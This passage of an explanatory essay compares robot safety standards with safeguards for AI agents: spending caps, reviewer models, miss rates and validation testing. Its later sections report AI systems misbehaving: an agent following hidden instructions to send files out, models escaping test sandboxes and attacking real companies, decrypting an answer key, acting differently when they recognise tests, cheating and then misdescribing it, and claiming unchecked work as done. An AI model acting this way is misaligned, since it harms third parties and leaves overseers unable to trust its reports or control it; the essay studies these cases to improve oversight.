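Researchers can't ethically injure volunteers to find out how much force is harmful. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, injury limits come mostly from dead bodies, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents, which don't reliably show where mild injury begins in a living person. Pain begins before injury, and researchers can measure it without harming anyone, but they have to rely on each person's own judgment, and people differ widely. Fraunhofer's pain thresholds for the breastbone ranged from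 15 to 240 newtons.

A limit based on the onset of pain also slows robots down. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) calls the existing limits "extremely restrictive in terms of efficiency". The researchers clamped 40 men in their twenties and recorded when the pain began and when the men could no longer bear it. A limit based on the second threshold would let robots move faster. But the men were told they would reach that threshold when the pain became hard to endure or when they felt that continuing might injure them, so a limit set there would leave little margin for older or frailer workers.

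Setting the limit at the onset of injury would be a compromise. The Fraunhofer team estimates from a few early studies that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load at which pain begins. If that ratio held for each person's breastbone, an impact of 280 newtons would bruise anyone whose pain began below about 93 newtons. More than half of the recorded pain thresholds were lower. This very rough calculation suggests that ISO's force limit for the chest may be less cautious than its critics assume.

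Some engineers try to make robots faster without increasing the harm from contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that most force-limiting methods assume contact is always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when everyone is far away. It cites work that switches between force limiting and speed-and-separation monitoring depending on the distance between the robot and people. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi instead designed a controller that makes the arm behave as if it were lighter. In the chest example, halving the robot's effective mass would raise the permitted speed from 0.63 to 0.84 metres per second.

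### Capping an agent's blast radius

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do, or blast radius. It says better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the blast radius keeps growing as agents become more capable and get more access. Like a force limit, a cap on the blast radius works whatever caused the failure.

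The table lists some of these caps and what each one still allows. Anthropic describes all of them except the spending cap, which is an obvious addition for an agent that handles money.

| Cap | At the billing company | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can look up invoices but not change them | It can copy them |
| A folder that allows writing but not deleting | The agent can edit code but not remove files | It may overwrite a file with something useless |
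| A spending cap | Refunds stop at $2,000 a day | Up to $2,000 a day goes to the wrong people |
| Credentials kept outside | The agent gets a temporary pass for one session, which the company can revoke | It can misuse whatever the pass allows |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | The agent can contact only approved addresses | Data can leave through an approved address |

Combining caps helps, but only the spending cap puts a known limit on the company's remaining loss. The committee hopes that a robot within its force limit will cause a bruise at worst, whereas an agent within its read-only access could copy anything from one invoice to all of them.

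### When the harm has no unit

A force limit works because a blunt robot arm can injure a chest only through contact, and because researchers can measure how much contact people tolerate. DGUV also requires robots to stay within a pressure limit, because a weak arm with a knife can still cut someone. Padding lowers the pressure, but the force limit is still needed because a soft, heavy push can damage deeper tissue.

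For an AI agent, money is the closest equivalent to force. The payment system has the amount of each refund before it goes out, and the company can work out how much it can afford to lose. A loss of $2,000 a day is trivial for a bank and perhaps ruinous for a small shop, but each company can set its own limit without running impact tests on people.

Deleted records are a little harder to limit. Software can count them, and a company with good backups can estimate the cost of restoring them. But a million old log entries may be worth less than one unpaid invoice, so the company needs separate limits for different kinds of records, much as ISO has separate limits for the thigh and the face.

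The harm from leaking secrets depends very little on the amount of data. Suppose a company limits its agent to sending out one megabyte a day. At 100 bytes per customer, that is enough for the names and email addresses of 10,000 people. A single 16-character password takes only 16 bytes and may open the whole database. A cap low enough to block the password would also block almost everything else the agent sends.

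The leak from Cowork through an approved address shows that a cap can be placed on the wrong thing. Claude followed instructions hidden in a file and sent files to an outsider's account. The filter checked only the destination, but the harm depended on whose account received the files. Similarly, limiting a robot's force is not enough when it holds a blade, because the harm also depends on pressure.

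Anthropic's fix was a second check that lets a request through only if it belongs to the user's own session. Engineers have a good idea of which quantities matter when a robot hits a person's chest, but when data leaves a company, they may discover the next quantity that matters only after another leak. They may not notice the leak, since Anthropic says the log in such cases shows only a successful, authorised request.

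Reputation is harder still, because the damage depends on who hears about a mistake and how they react. An agent could send the same rude email to two customers, and one might delete it while the other posts it online, so software can't predict the damage from the email alone.

When an agent can harm third parties, the cap should be based on how much harm they can tolerate rather than on what the company can afford. If the billing agent wrongly charges a customer $50, the company may hardly notice, but the customer may be unable to pay the rent. The robot limits at least come from tests on people like those the robot might hit.

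Putting a price on these harms helps in deciding which risks to tackle first. Insurers cover data leaks, courts award damages, and a company can estimate how many customers it would lose in a scandal. But a cap has to stop the agent before the harm happens, so it must use something that software can measure at that moment. Software can read the amount of a refund, but not the eventual cost of a leaked file, which may depend on what a stranger does with it months later.

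### Permitted actions that add up

A robot's force limit applies to each contact separately, which makes sense if one bump doesn't make the next one worse. The Fraunhofer researchers hit their volunteers many times in a row, and Behrens and Pliske say other studies give no clear evidence that repeated brief impacts change the pain threshold much. For an agent, small harms usually do add up. An agent limited to $50 per refund can still issue 200 wrong refunds, for a total of $10,000, and one limited to ten customer records per query can copy 10,000 in a thousand queries.

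The company therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each action. Robot engineers use a similar mechanism, which *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* calls a virtual energy tank. The control software starts the tank with a fixed amount of energy and subtracts what the controller uses to drive the arm. The controller can't use more than the tank holds.

The tank also shows how such budgets can fail. It may run out before the robot finishes its task if it starts with too little energy, and it does not limit the robot in practice if it starts with far too much. Even a sensible amount can be dangerous if the robot releases it all at once, so some designs also limit how fast the energy flows out.

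Budgets for agents have the same weaknesses. At 30 refunds a minute, the refund agent would use up its $2,000 in 80 seconds. The cap would hold, but nobody would have time to step in before the money was gone, and customers with real claims would wait until the next day. A rate limit that spreads the money over the day gives people a chance to notice.

Choosing the size of the budget resembles choosing a percentile for pain. If the company sets the cap at a level that 99% of past days stayed below, the agent will run out on three or four ordinary days a year. At 75%, it will run out about one day in four. A lower cap reduces the worst loss but interrupts more legitimate work, and somebody has to decide how to weigh the two.

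A daily budget also resets each day, so an agent that wastes $2,000 a day unnoticed will lose $60,000 in 30 days. A monthly cap would limit the loss, but only a check on where the refunds go would reveal the mistake.

Caps on totals are much less useful against dangerous combinations of tools, such as reading invoices and sending emails. An agent can leak the invoices while staying well within its cap for each tool.

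### Body parts that a robot must never touch

The robot rules prohibit some contact entirely rather than capping it. DGUV says that a robot must never touch a worker's eyes or larynx, however gently. Designers are supposed to keep the arm away from them by limiting its range, lowering its path or putting up a guard. Part of the workplace may therefore still have a barrier, even if the robot can touch a worker's hands.

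The company could divide its agent's access in the same way. It can cap refunds, cloud spending and changes to records it can restore. Passwords and customers' private data belong behind a barrier, because the company has no figure for how much leakage it could tolerate.

This is awkward when the agent needs private data, as it may when reading customers' bug reports. The company could remove names and account numbers before the agent sees a report. If a bug appears only with real data, the agent could work on it in a separate session with no outgoing connections, and a developer could inspect the fix before copying it out.

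## How reliable the safeguard itself must be

A gap in a steel fence is easy to see, but a laser scanner can fail unnoticed. If a fault leaves its output stuck on "clear", the robot works as usual, and the fault is discovered only when a worker steps in and the arm keeps moving. Stopping distances and force limits protect people only while the scanner, controller and brakes work, so the robot standards also limit how often those parts may fail.

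### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related machine controls, grades safety functions from a to e by their rate of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, as with the stuck scanner. A fault that only stops the robot needlessly doesn't count. The hourly rates below come from IDEC, and the last column converts them for a function that runs around the clock.

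| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

A company that ran 1,000 level d functions around the clock would still expect roughly one to nine dangerous failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a failure can injure a worker only if the worker enters the robot's area before anyone finds the fault.

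According to IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' research institute, engineers derive the required level from the risk assessment's grades for severity, exposure and avoidance. The level a design reaches depends on the quality of its parts, the share of dangerous faults that its self-tests find, and its structure, which falls into one of five categories.

| Category | Structure | Effect of a single fault | Highest level |
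|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Can remove the protection | b |
| 1 | One channel with well-tried parts | Can remove the protection, but is less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel with automatic tests | Can remove the protection until the next test | d |
| 3 | Two channels | The protection remains, but some faults stay hidden and may add up | e |
| 4 | Two channels with thorough tests | The protection remains, and the tests find faults before they add up | e |

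In a typical two-channel stop, the scanner's signal goes to two processors, and each controls its own switch for the motor power. If one switch welds shut, the other still cuts the power, and a self-test should reveal the welded switch before the other one fails too. A Category 2 system has no such backup, so it has to test itself often. IFA's simplified method requires at least 100 tests for each time the stop is needed. If workers trigger the stop once an hour, the system must test itself at least every 36 seconds.

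A weak part can lower the level of the whole safety function. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the example of a protective stop that has to halt both a robot and its gripper. If the robot's stop reaches level b and the gripper's reaches c, the whole function can be rated no higher than b, unless the engineers know the exact failure rates. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The external equipment that detects a danger reaches level e, but the humanoid's own reaction has no level because its failure rate has not been established. A company would have a similar problem if it paired a highly reliable alarm with an untested way of revoking its agent's credentials.

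### What the 2025 edition requires

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d and Category 3 for the safety functions of every industrial robot, however small. The 2025 edition sets requirements for robots by class and for complete installations by function. The table combines the class requirements from Ferraro and colleagues with some of the defaults in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO committee.

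| Where it applies | Required level |
|---|---|
| Safety functions of a Class I robot | At least b |
| Safety functions of a Class II robot | d with Category 3, or d with fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures in 10 million hours |
| Emergency stop of the installation | c by default |
| Protective stop | d by default |
| Enabling function | d by default |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 mm/s | d by default |

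The standards treat the emergency stop as a backup for when other measures have failed, so it has a lower level than the protective stop, which workers rely on every time they step into the shared space.

Integrators can deviate from the defaults if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing these defaults as informative, but ISO (2025) lists it as normative, which makes it part of the requirements. Since September 2026, companies that follow the new edition can presume that they meet the matching requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive.

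The biggest change for Class II robots is that a low enough failure rate can now replace the second channel. The limit of 4.43 failures in 10 million hours is less than half the highest rate that level d allows. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft with staff at the controls maker KEBA, raises the question of whether single-channel safety systems would follow. Replacing the second channel this way seems reasonable for parts whose failure rates engineers know well, but it would be much riskier for a component whose failure rate nobody can calculate.

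### Faults that nobody can calculate

Engineers can calculate how likely random hardware faults are because parts wear out at fairly stable rates. A manufacturer that has sold a million relays and knows how many have failed can estimate how long the next one will last.

Systematic faults come from mistakes in the specification, design, installation or use, and they remain until someone corrects them. A program that mishandles a certain input will do so every time, and it doesn't wear out with use. IFA warns that even the most favourable failure figures are "of no benefit" if engineers overlook something fundamental. The standard therefore has no failure rate for these faults and instead requires good practice, such as careful documentation, testing, and ideally a review of the specification by someone outside the project.

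A second channel doesn't necessarily help either. In IFA's example, a machine has two ordinary controllers, one in each channel, and a voltage surge in the power supply disables both. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and Categories 2, 3 and 4 require measures against it. IFA considers diversity, meaning channels that work in different ways, a major benefit in general, but two copies of the same program don't provide it.

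### AI inside a robot's safety function

An AI system that looks for people near a robot can have both kinds of fault. Its computer can break down, and its model can fail to recognise a person even when the computer is working. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, note that AI perception is probabilistic, but industrial standards require deterministic behaviour. In their prototype, a language model turns written safety rules into checks that software can run, and duplicate hardware runs perception, computation and control in parallel. They present this as a path towards Category 3 and level d, not as a certified system. The duplicate hardware protects against a chip failure, but if both copies run the same detector on similar images, they will probably miss the same person.

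In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, Bricher and Müller (2025) tested how well four deep-learning methods could find people near a robot arm while it tightened screws on an engine block. All four used one depth camera. With the best method, each cycle took 22.8 seconds, compared with 27.0 seconds with a laser scanner, mainly because the arm could keep moving fast until the person was closer.

That method was also the slowest to react, taking up to 812 milliseconds to slow the arm down, long enough for a person to walk 1.3 metres. The fastest method took up to 305 milliseconds, but it located the person less accurately. In certain poses, the system didn't detect a person at all. Bricher and Müller tested only one person and one task, and say that their framework is "not a certified or deployable safety system".

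They suggest using the share of failed detections to estimate reliability for the safety standards. That share seems hard to convert into a rate per hour. If the network doesn't recognise a crouching person, it will probably miss that person every time they crouch. A worker might crouch twice a year in one job and twice a minute in another, so the failure rate depends on the job as well as the network.

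One way around this is to let AI make the robot more cautious but never less. Slovák, Melicher and colleagues (2021), in *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*, built a workplace where the robot slows down or stops for anything that enters its zones, except supply trolleys with radio tags. A trained recognition program checks whether an object is a person, and anything it recognizes as a person is never exempt. If the program misses someone, the robot still slows down, unless the system also mistakes that person for a tagged trolley.

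### Reviewer models and their catch rates

By contrast, reviewer models for AI agents usually grant exemptions. The sandbox blocks an action by default, the agent asks to carry it out anyway, and the reviewer decides whether to allow it. Mistakenly approving an action removes the protection, whereas failing to detect a person in Slovák and colleagues' workplace does not.

OpenAI's auto-review uses a separate agent for this, which considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action. Trębacz and colleagues give a good reason for the separation. The main agent may treat the approval boundary as an obstacle to finishing its task, and the reviewer has no such task. A reviewer model also isn't subject to approval fatigue.

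In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer refused 7 of 720 requests. After 4 of those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. These numbers measure how often the reviewer interrupts the agent, but not how many dangerous actions the reviewer misses. OpenAI measured the misses with partly synthetic test cases because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

| Reviewer | Test | Caught |
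|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's auto-review | Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers | 90.3% |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Injected instructions, three kinds of attack | 99.3% |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Injected instructions, all kinds of attack | 90.2% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Overeager actions | About 83% |

The 99.3% covers only attempts to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer let the missed cases through mostly because they weren't serious enough to block. The figure for auto mode comes from Anthropic, which probably used different cases, so the figures don't show which company's reviewer is better.

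The number of dangerous actions that get through depends on how common they are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, and the reviewer misses 9.7% of those. Out of 10 million actions, 720,000 would go to the reviewer, 720 of them would be dangerous, and about 70 of those would get through, or about one in 143,000 of all actions.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an assumption. If it were right, the snapshot would contain less than one dangerous action on average, and most of the seven refusals would be false alarms. If all seven refusals were justified and the reviewer missed 9.7% of dangerous actions, about 1 in 93 reviewed actions would be dangerous. About 1 in 13,000 of all actions would then be dangerous and get through.

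Both estimates leave out any harm the agent does inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never sees. They also assume that nobody is trying to fool the reviewer, but OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, and they don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees.

### Misses per action and failures per hour

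One miss in 143,000 actions and the one failure in a million hours that level d allows measure different things, though the figures may look fairly close. A performance level measures how often a safeguard breaks, whether or not anyone needs it at the time. A broken safeguard may miss everyone until somebody repairs it. A reviewer's miss rate measures how often a safeguard in perfect working order gets a decision wrong.

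A company can compare them only if it knows how fast its agents work. At 100 actions an hour, a single agent would get a dangerous action past the reviewer about once every 1,430 hours. That rate is about seven times the highest allowed at level a, the lowest grade. With 100 such agents, it would happen about every 14 hours.

Even this comparison favors the reviewer in one way, because a broken scanner harms nobody while the area is empty, whereas a dangerous action goes ahead every time the reviewer misses one. But many of these actions would do less harm than a blow from a robot arm, and a company may be able to undo some of them.

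A measure from IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, is a closer match. IFA explains that, for functions needed no more than once a year, the standard uses the probability that the function fails when needed. A reviewer's miss rate is also a probability of this kind, but the reviewer is needed far more often. If workers on a walkway stepped into a robot's space ten times an hour, and a scanner missed 9.7% of these entries, it would fail to protect someone about once an hour, and no integrator could use it as the only safeguard.

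### When two checks are better than one

Adding a second reviewer seems an obvious way to reduce the misses. If both have to approve an action, a dangerous one gets through only if both miss it:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first has missed

If the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, the second is as likely to catch a problem the first missed as any other problem. The table uses the earlier assumptions and a miss rate of 9.7% for each reviewer.

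| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches | Combined miss rate | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90.3% (unrelated errors) | 0.9% | 1 in 1.5 million |
| 50% | 4.9% | 1 in 286,000 |
| None (identical errors) | 9.7% | 1 in 143,000 |

The second reviewer could therefore cut the misses by a factor of ten or not reduce them, and we can't tell which from its own catch rate.

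*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule of probability to an agent with three layers of checks. One layer checks whether the plan fits the user's wishes and the rules, another whether the current situation permits it, and a third whether it stays safe while the agent carries it out. The paper also gives a lower bound that holds even if the layers' errors are related. If each layer works 99% of the time, all three work at the same time at least 97% of the time. The bound is useful because each layer has a different job and safety depends on all of them. For two reviewers looking for the same danger, the corresponding guarantee is much weaker, because it ensures only that together they will miss no more than the better one misses alone.

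When the agent and its reviewer come from the same model family, their errors seem likely to be related. OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent, like the agent whose requests it judges. Such models probably have similar training and blind spots, so a misleading file may fool both. Unlike in synthetic tests, the agent has already judged a real request acceptable, and a similar model may be inclined to agree. Trębacz and colleagues give no figure for how often the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake.

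IFA's advice on diversity suggests combining checks that work in different ways. For example, a rule in the payment system that stops refunds at $2,000 a day doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, so a misleading explanation can't affect it. Anthropic likewise concludes that defences inside the model aren't enough on their own. But it designed Claude Code's auto mode for situations where limits on the agent's surroundings aren't available, and there the reviewer may be the only channel.

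Tools that read a model's internal activity, such as probes, might provide another kind of check, since they don't depend on how a request looks. Anthropic counts probes among its defences inside the model, so by its own reasoning they can't be the only safeguard either. They could still be useful as a second channel if they catch some of what a reviewer misses, but somebody would also have to measure how often both miss the same requests.

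Category 3 also offers a test that doesn't require failure rates, which is whether the protection survives a single fault. The company with the billing software can apply this test to every action its agent might request by assuming that the reviewer has wrongly approved the action and looking for whatever would still prevent or limit the harm. The daily cap would limit the harm from a refund, and the agent should have no credential that lets it delete the live database. If the company finds no such protection for an action, it should keep that action blocked or send it to a developer as well as the reviewer.

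## Validation: what must be measured before and after a barrier is removed

Robot engineers calculate a performance level from a safety system's parts, assuming that the scanner is mounted in the right place and wired to the right stop. They check that assumption through validation, which means showing by measurement and test that the installed system meets its safety requirements. OSHA tells employers that trusting the integrator or visually inspecting the robot cell is not enough.

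### Stopping time and contact force

A robot may have a fence on three sides and a laser scanner across the open front, where a worker might reach in to pick up a dropped part. COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021) explains how to check that the arm would stop in time. It is one of more than 20 test protocols for collaborative robots from the COVR project, according to Fraunhofer IFF's *Research and Development in Robotic Systems*.

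The tester lets the robot warm up for an hour and gives it the tool, workpiece and program it will use in production. An actuator then triggers the scanner in place of a person, and a wire attached to the arm measures how far the arm travels before it stops. Nobody can tell in advance which point on the path is the worst place to stop, so the tester tries several and repeats each test ten times.

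COVR's worked example shows why one run is not enough. It gives figures for three of the ten runs, with positions measured along the arm's path.

| Run | Time to stop | Where the scanner must detect a person | Where it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 s | 1.844 m | 1.85 m | Pass |
| 2 | 0.53 s | 1.898 m | 1.85 m | Fail |
| 10 | 0.51 s | 1.886 m | 1.85 m | Fail |

After the first run, the scanner seems to be far enough out, with 6 millimetres to spare. In the second run, the arm takes 0.04 seconds longer to stop. A walking person covers another 6.4 centimetres in that time, so the scanner is too close. A single failed run fails the setup, and the engineer must then move the scanner or slow the robot and start again. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 also doesn't let engineers rely on an average. If they measure the response time, they must use the highest of ten measurements, according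 to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*.

To measure contact, the tester lets the robot hit or clamp a device that imitates a body part. A spring simulates the stiffness of the body, a pad can simulate soft tissue, and sensors record force and pressure. DGUV recommends a spring of 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen, 75 for a hand and 150 for the forehead. The robot fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit for that body part. In practice, changing the spring made little difference to the measured force, so DGUV allows testers to use the 75 newtons per millimetre spring alone if the robot can't reach the head or neck.

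ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) specifies test methods for measuring contact between a robot and a person, and supports the annex on force-limited robots in ISO (2025). It covers both a device with a movable measuring unit and a fixed device. The tester converts the fixed device's readings because, unlike a person hit in open space, the device doesn't recoil. The specification also includes rules for calibration and templates for the report. It doesn't cover how to identify the contacts worth measuring, or who should measure them. If the risk assessment overlooks a place where the arm could trap a hand, accurate measurements elsewhere won't reveal it.

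### Worst cases, records and repeated tests

A robot may be programmed to move slowly, but the program can contain mistakes. If no safety function monitors the speed, COVR requires testers to run the robot at its maximum speed. For contact tests, DGUV similarly requires testers to switch off any limit on force or speed that isn't a safety function, or else assume the worst case.

Integrators add the completed test forms to the risk assessment. COVR also advises them to back up the tested program and lock the controller, because any change to the program requires revalidation. The periodic checks that OSHA recommends should also catch a raised speed limit or a changed workpiece.

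The robot can also change without anyone touching its settings, because joints and brakes wear out and a crash may bend a part. DGUV calls for yearly inspections, and Universal Robots' *Testing Stopping Performance* recommends periodic stopping tests, since the safeguards may have to move if the robot takes longer to stop. Robots that continuously monitor their own stopping time and distance don't need these tests.

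### The same steps for an agent

No standard prescribes the agent tests in this table. They are analogies.

| Robot cell | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Set off the scanner and time the stop | Revoke a working agent's credentials and time its last successful action |
| Test with the heaviest load at the highest speed | Test with the widest access and the highest rate of actions the agent will have |
| Ignore limits that aren't safety functions | Ignore instructions in the prompt, such as "never delete anything" |
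| Press the arm against a measuring device | Try to make the agent cause harm in a copy of the system with fake data |
| File the results with the risk assessment | Record the model version, prompt, tools and permissions with the results |
| Repeat after a change of tool, speed or layout | Repeat after a change of model, prompt or tool |

The company with the billing software could do the stopping test in an afternoon. It could start the refund agent on a test account, revoke its credentials ten times, and use the longest delay to estimate how much the company could lose before the agent stops.

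In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make the agent cause harm. They look for requests, files or situations that make the agent misbehave or its safeguards fail. Anthropic recommends testing new remote tools with fake data in a contained environment, unless the tools are in Anthropic's own directory, which it reviews continually.

The next step is a period of real work with detailed logs and the old barrier still in place. The billing agent could propose refunds for a few weeks while an employee issues them, and the company could compare the agent's proposals with the employee's decisions. The agent's own account of its work isn't a substitute for this comparison. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions in which agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code. For 186 of these items, or 57.8%, the logs contained no check between the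 edit and the claim.

Many of those edits may have been fine, but nobody had shown that they were. The study also found text resembling passwords or access keys in the logs of 16 sessions. A company that logs everything its agents do may therefore be copying secrets into its logs, and should remove them before storing the logs.

### Why OpenAI needed both real and synthetic cases

Before its reviewer model could take over from users, OpenAI had to show that the model wouldn't keep blocking harmless work and would stop dangerous actions.

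Trębacz and colleagues sampled OpenAI's own coding sessions from March 2026 and looked at requests that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests to act outside the sandbox. When actions inside the sandbox are included, 99.93% of the agents' actions could go ahead.

A reviewer that approved every request would have scored 100% on this test. The users' approvals are also a poor standard of safety, because people approve many harmful requests in experiments. Dangerous actions are rare in real traffic, so for the second, OpenAI used the partly synthetic cases described in the previous section. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100% on those, so a reviewer has to tell the two kinds of request apart to do well on both tests.

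Another of OpenAI's tests used whole sequences of actions from a benchmark called MonitoringBench. The reviewer caught 96.1% of them, but a sequence counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, even if that rejection came too late to prevent the harm.

OpenAI continues to track refusals, delays and cases in which users override the reviewer. At launch, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting, and more powerful models did better in OpenAI's tests. Switching to one of them might well improve the reviewer, but it would also replace the safeguard, so both kinds of test would need repeating.

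### What a clean record proves

Suppose the billing company runs its agent 1,000 times and finds no leaks. Let p be the true chance of a leak in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ 3/n

The 3 arises because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.3%. An agent that handles 500 tasks a day could have a leak rate just below this and still leak data once or twice a day.

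| Failure rate to rule out | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 runs | About 300 runs |
| More than 1 in 10,000 runs | About 30,000 runs |
| More than 1 in a million hours, the limit for level d | About 3 million hours, or 340 years |

Running 100 agents at once would cut the 340 years to 3.4, provided their work is varied enough for the hours to count as independent. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the company would need roughly 47,000 runs instead of 30,000.

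By this standard, COVR's ten runs prove very little, because ten passes in a row can't even rule out a failure rate of 25%. But each robot test gives a stopping time, so the engineer can see how much margin is left and how much the times vary. The tests also use the worst-case load and speed, and the failure rates of the hardware come from long experience with its parts. By contrast, a clean run by an agent usually doesn't show how close the agent came to leaking something.

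Synthetic cases reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the company wants fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests to be both dangerous and approved. The reviewer then has to catch more than 90% of the dangerous ones. Testing it on about 30 synthetic dangerous requests without a miss would show this, instead of 30,000 ordinary ones.

The saving depends on dangerous requests being that rare and on the 30 cases resembling those the agent will meet. Generating more cases doesn't necessarily help. If a company makes 30,000 test cases by changing the names and amounts in 30 stories, its evidence is closer to that from 30 trials than from 30,000.

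### A barrier that wasn't there

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of those runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

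Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, although the prompt said there was none, and both Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests, believed there was none. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

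Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. COVR's protocol has the tester set off the scanner for the same reason. A company could have a small program inside the sandbox try to contact an outside server the company owns, and begin the tests only if the attempt fails. It could repeat this check before every batch of tests, since a change to the network can open a route at any time.

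This check would reveal a connection that someone forgot to close, but it would not rule out an agent making a new opening, as OpenAI's models did by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. It also doesn't help when testers open the connection on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a British test in which Claude Mythos 5 had permission to use the internet and took unauthorised actions there.

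The incidents were hard to find afterwards. If Anthropic had read a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts, it would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six runs. The full review relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, which had happened in January.

It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. By then, the earliest incident was more than six months old. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by its July report hadn't noticed anything either.

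Before July, Anthropic's record would have looked clean. The 3/n rule applies only to failures that somebody would notice, so a company also has to test its detection. It could plant a few harmless violations in the logs and see how many its reviewers find.

### When the tests leave something out

Anthropic's tests of these models before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. None of the tests was a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since added one, but thinks other gaps are likely to remain. Similarly, an integrator who measures every contact on the list will miss any contact the list omits.

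A safeguard's score can also change with the test cases. Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic replayed the three incidents from its July report and found that auto mode would have blocked 66% of the actions in one, 55% in another and only 7% in the third. Some of the actions in each run were presumably harmless, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the 83%. But Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have largely failed to stop the third attack. The reason may be that the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode was instructed to allow.

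A company that repeats its tests after every change can still miss a change for the worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting boundaries and one without. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. When scores vary a lot between runs, a test can detect only large changes, so a small drop may need more testing before anyone dismisses it as noise.

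### When the model recognises the test

A robot arm takes the same time to stop whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic has seen a Claude model identify the benchmark it was taking and decrypt the answer key. Anthropic also warns that models may behave better when they notice an evaluation, which would make the results look too good.

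Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise and counted how often each model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. It might have refused to do the same to a real company, in which case the test overstates the danger.

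The original incident makes that explanation less reassuring. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's statements about its situation were therefore a poor guide to its actions.

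Asking models about their behaviour afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to check its hacking tests for cheating, meaning actions that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. All five models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked about the cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

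The billing company can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by building them from its own past work, with real bug reports and the usual tools but fake customer data. It still can't be sure that the agent won't notice. Tests of the barrier mostly avoid this problem, because if the agent has no credential for the live database, the database will reject its commands whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested.

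### Who checks the evidence

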